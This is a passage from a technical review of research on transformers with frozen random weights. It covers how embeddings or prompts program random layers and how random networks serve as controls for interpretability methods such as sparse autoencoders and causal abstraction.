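The attention-only random network did much better on parentheses, scoring 94.4 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor recall results to a failure of optimization, since the network is provably universal. This is plausible, because the fully trained attention-only network also struggles, scoring 8.4 percent on a single retrieval, which is worse than guessing. But the theorem guarantees a match only for targets whose vectors have as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens, here 30. Nobody has shown that such a small attention-only network can perform 2-hop recall, so limited capacity may also contribute.

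The random network works well only with layer normalization, which the theorem excludes. Universality in the proven sense is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success in practice. The details of the frozen weights also matter. When Liu and colleagues added frozen random feed-forward layers to the normalized networks, the random transformer fell to 66.2 percent, while the hand-built one stayed at 100 percent.

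The success of embedding-only training doesn't settle the choice between Zhong and Andreas's two hypotheses, that transformers learn algorithms easily or that they contain them from the start. The training succeeds only if a suitable embedding exists and gradient descent can find it. Success is evidence that the frozen layers can already carry out the algorithm, but it doesn't rule out that the architecture also makes the search easy.

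### Programming a random layer with a prompt

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take the program reading further. They leave the embedding random as well and control the network through a soft prompt, a sequence of freely chosen vectors placed before the input. They prove that a single random attention layer with one head can approximate any Hölder function on a bounded smooth surface. A function is Hölder if

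$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,\|x-y\|^{\alpha}$$

for some constant *C* and some exponent *α* between 0 and 1, which rules out jumps.

The proof makes attention imitate a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given values $y_i$ of the function at *n* sample points $x_i$, it predicts the value at a new point *x* as a weighted average in which near points count more:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\;y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

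Softmax attention is also an average with exponential weights. When the squared distance is expanded, the term $\|x\|^2$ cancels between numerator and denominator, leaving an exponent that is linear in *x*, like an attention score. Each prompt vector can therefore represent one sample point. It has to satisfy $d_{\text{in}}+1$ linear equations to get the right score for every *x*, and one more to contribute the value $y_i$. If the layer is wide enough, random weights make these equations solvable with probability 1. Adding a constant to all the prompt's scores makes the input's attention to itself negligible.

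The random layer contains no information about *f*. The prompt stores the function's values, and the layer interpolates between them. This strongly supports the claim that random attention is a general-purpose machine, but the program here is a table of samples that has to be long. For *α* = 1 on a two-dimensional surface, the mean squared error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of prompt vectors, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many vectors.

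A lookup table cannot explain ten-digit addition because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of numbers. If a random transformer adds correctly, its embedding must encode something far more compact. Hsu and Lai also calculate their prompts by solving equations, so their theorem does not show whether training would find those prompts.

### Which part of attention matters

If random layers act as a machine, which of their parts make it programmable? Dong and colleagues froze different parts of a transformer and trained the rest. In their Frozen-QK model, only the query and key matrices keep their random values. Comparing it with MixiT, whose fixed mixing does not depend on the input, isolates what random queries and keys contribute.

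| Model | Retrieval | Chained retrieval | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 99.99% | 2.78 |
| Frozen-QK | 97.0% | 96.7% | 3.07 |
| MixiT | 11.2% | 48.6% | 3.73 |

Induction heads still form in Frozen-QK. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it, and in the second layer, the final marker attends to the correct value. As in a random transformer, training controls the vectors that the random matrices compare. In MixiT, the attention weights between positions stay the same however the vectors change.

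In support of this, Dong and colleagues prove that one layer of attention with random queries and keys, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate, on a bounded domain, any continuous function whose outputs each depend only on the current and earlier tokens. The proof fails for MixiT because MixiT's attention step is linear in the input, and retrieval is not a linear function.

Retrieval requires attention that depends on the content of the tokens, but the query and key matrices do not have to be learned. This fits the random transformer's perfect score on recall. The Frozen-QK result is weaker evidence about whether the circuits are present before training, because Frozen-QK trains its value matrices and feed-forward layers. In the networks that Dong and colleagues used for memorization, Frozen-QK trained about 92 percent of the parameters. Its induction heads form during training,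 with the help of those parameters.

Frozen-QK scores slightly lower on retrieval than Zhong and Andreas's random transformer, although much more of it is trained. This may be because Dong and colleagues trained it on 40,000 fixed sequences, while Zhong and Andreas generated ten million.

### Whether only transformers have this property

Zhong and Andreas write that embeddings can bring out these circuits in random transformers but not in LSTMs. Their experiments do not test this difference, because the LSTM they used was fully trained. A fair test would also freeze the LSTM and train only its embeddings.

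Lu and colleagues had done so in 2021, on other tasks. The table shows the best version of their frozen random LSTM, which includes the skip connections and position embeddings that transformers have. In ListOps, the model computes the value of nested expressions, such as the maximum of a list. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs.

| Task | Transformer, fully trained | Transformer, frozen random | LSTM, fully trained | LSTM, frozen random |
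|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 100% | 100% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| ListOps | 38% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 91.7% | 99.5% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 61.7% | 73.6% | 43.5% |

The frozen LSTM fails on exclusive-or and ListOps, but so does the fully trained one, so we can't infer anything about freezing from these failures. On MNIST, the two frozen networks do equally well, at about the level of a linear classifier on the raw pixels. They differ only on CIFAR-10, where freezing lowers accuracy by 30 points for the LSTM and 9 for the transformer, although the fully trained transformer had fewer layers than the frozen one. This is some evidence that random transformers are easier to program than random LSTMs, but it comes from image classification. The claim hasn't been tested on recall or addition.

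### Random layers compared with pretrained ones

Lu and colleagues found that layers pretrained on text usually do better on unrelated tasks than random layers. They also tried an intermediate case, drawing each layer's weights at random with the same mean and standard deviation as the weights in that layer of the pretrained network.

| Task | Pretrained on text | Random, pretrained statistics | Random, standard |
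|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a masked string | 100% | 100% | 75.8% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 37.4% | 34.3% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 11.0% | 9.3% |

On the masked strings, giving random weights the same statistics as the pretrained weights closes the whole gap between the random and pretrained networks, so no learned circuit was necessary. Whether a random network has an ability therefore depends on how its weights are drawn. The exception is CIFAR-10, where the same statistics made the network worse, so better statistics do not explain all of the benefit of pretraining. Pretraining also sped up learning. Both networks solve exclusive-or, but the random one needed about 40 times as many training steps.

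*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026), a small single-author study, reports a much larger gap for a recent model. It froze six layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, an open language model from Google, and compared them with a frozen random transformer of the same width and depth that used GPT-2's initialization. The figures are the share of wrong bits on sequences of length 30, where guessing gives 0.5.

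| Task | Frozen Gemma layers | Frozen random layers, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.181 | 0.283 and 0.308 |
| Binary addition | 0.209 | 0.380 and 0.379 |
| Rule 90 (a cellular automaton) | 0.252 | 0.474 and 0.493 |

In a simulated robot task with two cubes, a single frozen Gemma layer succeeded in 60 percent of trials on average, while random layers succeeded in 1 percent or less. The Gemma average covers three training runs, two of which did well and one of which failed completely.

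Differences in set-up could explain why these results seem to contradict Zhong and Andreas, whose random transformers add perfectly. Bektursun feeds in bits or robot states through a linear map, which is more restrictive than a table with a free vector for every token and every position. On the program reading, this leaves less room for the program. Bektursun's random control also has six layers, while Zhong and Andreas used two, and added depth hurts random transformers. The study shows that random layers are a poor substitute for pretrained ones under these conditions, but not that they lack the capacity to add.

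### The route that full training takes

None of this shows that full training reaches its solutions in the same way. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the mechanisms in random transformers gradually develop into those of fully trained networks or whether full training produces its mechanisms differently. The similar attention patterns and circular embeddings suggest a connection, but the task may require them. For example, any attention network that retrieves a value has to link the query to that value somehow.

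At width 16, only fully trained networks learned modular addition, so full training must have built something in the layers that embedding-only training could not find in the random ones. At width 1,024, both methods succeed, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the fully trained network uses what its random layers could already compute or replaces it.

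## Random networks as a test of interpretability methods

Internally, a random transformer looks much like a fully trained one, with the induction-like attention and circular number embeddings that Zhong and Andreas found. Its layers learned nothing, even though researchers usually take such findings as evidence of what a network's layers have learned. Researchers can therefore use random networks to test which interpretability methods detect learning and which detect something else.

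### Clock or Pizza

More than one algorithm for modular addition can use circular embeddings. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two that trained networks use. Both place the number *a* at the angle $wa$ on a circle, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, *p* is the modulus and *k* sets the spacing. An ordinary clock face has *p* = 12 and *k* = 1.

To add 10 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds the angles 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two embeddings, because $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$. Zhong and Andreas used the Pizza algorithm in their six-dimensional design. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle in the direction 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. This needs only averages and absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily. The Pizza algorithm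 fails on opposite numbers such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the center of the circle.

The weakness shows in the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer *c*:

$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. Zhong and colleagues built two measures on this difference. Gradient symmetricity, *s*, is the average cosine similarity between the output's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. Distance irrelevance, *q*, compares how much the correct answer's score $L_{i,j}$ varies among pairs with the same difference *d* and among all pairs:

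$$s=\underset{a,b,c}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)\qquad q=\frac{\mathrm{avg}_d\,\mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

A pure Pizza depends on the embeddings only through their average, so *s* = 1. Its correct scores depend only on the difference $a-b$, so *q* = 0. For a pure Clock, the similarity of the two gradients is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs.

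| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, typical Pizza | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Trained, typical Clock | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Random transformer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Zhong and Andreas call their result "consistent with a Clock-like solution". The distance irrelevance supports this, since Clocks usually score above 0.4. The gradient symmetricity of 0.88 doesn't fit well. Zhong and colleagues use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock, and although 0.88 is below the 0.98 they take as the mark of a Pizza, it is much closer to that than to the Clock's value. The scores could come from a hybrid, which Zhong and colleagues consider possible, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

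They could also come from many Pizzas at once. Circles with different spacings have their weak spots at different pairs, so adding their scores evens out the dependence on distance and may raise distance irrelevance. Results from Zhong and colleagues give some reason to expect Pizzas here. When they blended a network's attention with uniform attention, more uniform attention and greater width both favored the Pizza. A random transformer of width 1,024 is wide, and its attention starts out nearly uniform, although training the embeddings can sharpen it.

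A more direct test would be to keep only one circle of the embedding and check which sums the network still gets right. When Zhong and colleagues did this with trained networks, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Zhong and Andreas report only the two summary scores, which Zhong and colleagues developed on one-layer networks with a modulus of 59. Those scores are not enough to show that the random transformer is a Clock.

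### Reading the weights

Zhong and Andreas warn that researchers who inspect a network's parameter matrices but not its behavior on natural data may be fundamentally limited in what they can find out about learned behavior. They base this warning on their finding that even random networks can run algorithms.

This is clearly true of the intermediate layers. The same frozen layers could very probably be used in an adder, a parenthesis checker and a recall network, each with its own embeddings. Anyone who examined only the weights of those layers would have to explain all three networks in the same way.

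The warning is too broad if it applies to all parameter matrices. The embedding is a parameter matrix too, and the circles are visible in it without running the network on any input. Researchers can also interpret matrices in combination, for example by multiplying the random query and key matrices with the trained embeddings to get the first layer's attention scores. The danger is in interpreting inner weights without the vectors that reach them. Zhong and Andreas also say that their networks confirm a proof by Wen and colleagues that attention patterns and weights can be quite arbitrary in transformers that recognize balanced parentheses of limited depth. Even a correct description of such a pattern may therefore reveal little about the transformer's algorithm.

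### Two kinds of control

Random weights can serve as a control in two ways, which test for different errors. A randomized model has random intermediate layers and no other parts trained to work with them, so it performs no task. If a method finds apparently learned features in it, they must come from the data, the architecture or the original embeddings, if those were kept. A random transformer with a trained embedding and unembedding does perform a task, and a good method should find that all its learning is in those two parts.

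This second control is hard to pass. The embeddings shape the vectors in every later layer, so a researcher could correctly find a representation of the sum after layer 2 but wrongly conclude that layer 2 learned to compute it. Ablation, in which researchers damage part of a network and measure the loss of accuracy, would not prevent that mistake. Giving the frozen layers new random weights would almost certainly ruin the network's accuracy, because training fitted the embeddings to the original ones. The layers are necessary for the computation even though they learned nothing. To find out what training contributed, researchers also have to compare the network before and after training.

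Zhong and Andreas suggested using random transformers to test learned feature dictionaries and automatic neuron labeling. The best-known test of feature dictionaries on random weights uses randomized models instead of their transformers.

### Sparse autoencoders on randomized models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

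$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Each direction $d_j$ and its activation $z_j$ make up a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept that the model uses. Since an SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, they have a language model write an explanation of each one, then score how well the explanation predicts when the latent is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether such scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

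| Version | Intermediate layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original starting values | Original starting values |
| Re-randomized, with embeddings | Random, same mean and variance as the trained weights | Random, same mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, without embeddings | Random, same mean and variance | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random vector every time a token occurs |

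For each SAE, they drew 100 latents at random. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was given passages that activated a latent and wrote an explanation of the latent. In the main test, called fuzzing, the model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. In a second test, called detection, it only had to identify which passages contained such tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

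On the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the vectors with broadly similar accuracy for trained and randomized models. On small models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the randomized versions scored lower, but the gap was smaller for larger models. The re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because only re-randomization preserves the size of the trained weights.

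An explanation of a latent can be good without describing anything the network learned. If a latent is active whenever a particular word occurs, "this latent responds to that word" is true and easy to check, and a random network preserves enough information about its input tokens to produce such latents. The noise control removes this information by giving the same word a different vector each time it occurs.

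To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, its token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds to only one token has a token entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has a token entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Token entropy therefore separates trained from random models where the explanation scores do not. However, the noise control also has high entropy, so high entropy is informative only in latents that also have good explanations. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

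Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do so well on random networks. Text may already consist of sparse combinations of features, and random layers may preserve that structure. If $x = Dz$ for a sparse vector $z$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which combines the same few features in new directions. Random layers might also make their inputs sparser. In toy experiments, passing word vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier for an SAE to reconstruct with few latents. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

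They also explain why their setting differs from embedding-only training. Two of their random versions have random embeddings, and the third has embeddings trained with the original layers and never adjusted to the random ones. None of these models contains a working circuit of the kind Zhong and Andreas found, so the SAE results don't show whether an SAE could recognize one.

Other studies did find a difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which agrees with Heap and colleagues' own results on small models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Their explanation is that a concept in text often coincides with a rare word, while a useful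 chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. This makes sense if random networks mainly preserve their input, because a fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, which preserving the input does not reveal.

The failure is therefore limited to certain scores on certain data. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one text collection and do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

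### Randomizing the autoencoder

A high score could also come from the SAE itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. One baseline froze the decoder at random directions, and another froze the encoder at random weights. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

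The table gives averages over three runs for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, with guessing scoring 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

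| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

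Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, usually the soft-frozen one. The strictly frozen versions do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

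The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, which leaves considerable room for learning, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of lining up with a given true feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, yet the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the causal editing score to 0.681. An SAE can therefore score fairly well on these tests with directions that are mostly random.

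An experiment with artificial data supports this more directly, because Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features. They generated vectors from 3,200 features, some common and some rare. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining 71 percent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the features behind the data. Korznikov and colleagues present all these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

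### Causal tests on untrained models

Many researchers consider interventions stronger evidence than scores of this kind. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. It requires that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task whose input is four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The answer is yes if "*w* equals *x*" and "*y* equals *z*" are both true or both false. A natural algorithm computes the two equalities first and then compares them. For red, red, blue, green, the first equality is true and the second is false, so the answer is no. An interchange intervention replaces the first equality with its value from another input, such as one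 that begins red, blue. Both equalities are now false, so the algorithm's answer becomes yes. The researcher makes the corresponding swap between the network's hidden vectors on the two inputs and checks whether the network's answer also changes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The method needs an alignment map φ to determine which part of the hidden vector to swap. The method applies φ to the vectors from both inputs, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and then applies the inverse of φ. Geiger and colleagues used rotations for φ and found them by gradient descent. In one of their small examples, a network had rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees. Swapping single neurons gave wrong answers, but swapping coordinates after φ had undone the rotation gave correct ones.

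Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors and that, for every possible output, each layer has some hidden vector that leads to it. Transformers with random weights meet the first condition almost surely.

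The proof works because φ can do the computing. As long as each input produces a distinct hidden vector, a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and put it in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map turns the result into a hidden vector that produces the required output. This is the same as the program reading, except that the algorithm is in the alignment map instead of the embedding.

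The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues found good alignments even in networks that don't. On the equality task, a flexible map reached over 80 percent interchange accuracy with a randomly initialized network. They also tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be Juana. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet the alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size, and worse for the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters.

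In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, a flexible map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training. By contrast, a linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. A rotation can determine which directions to swap, but it can't compute whether two objects are equal or which name came first, so if a linear map succeeds, the network itself must have done more of the computation.

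Linear maps are still an incomplete solution, because some networks may represent information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues also found cases where the linear map's accuracy exceeded the model's own, so even a rotation may contribute to solving the task. They say they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps.

The map can also be tested on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low, so it had probably memorized facts about particular names. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers pass the equivalent test on modular addition, solving problems that were left out of training.

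The evidence largely supports the defense that these results discredit particular metrics rather than causal analysis in general. The perfect scores on untrained models came from very flexible maps tested on familiar names, and restricting the map or changing the names exposed the problem. But intervening on a network doesn't by itself prevent misleading scores, because the soft-frozen SAEs did as well as fully trained ones on causal editing. A causal score is evidence about the network only to the extent that the same procedure, with the same freedom to fit, scores worse on a random control.
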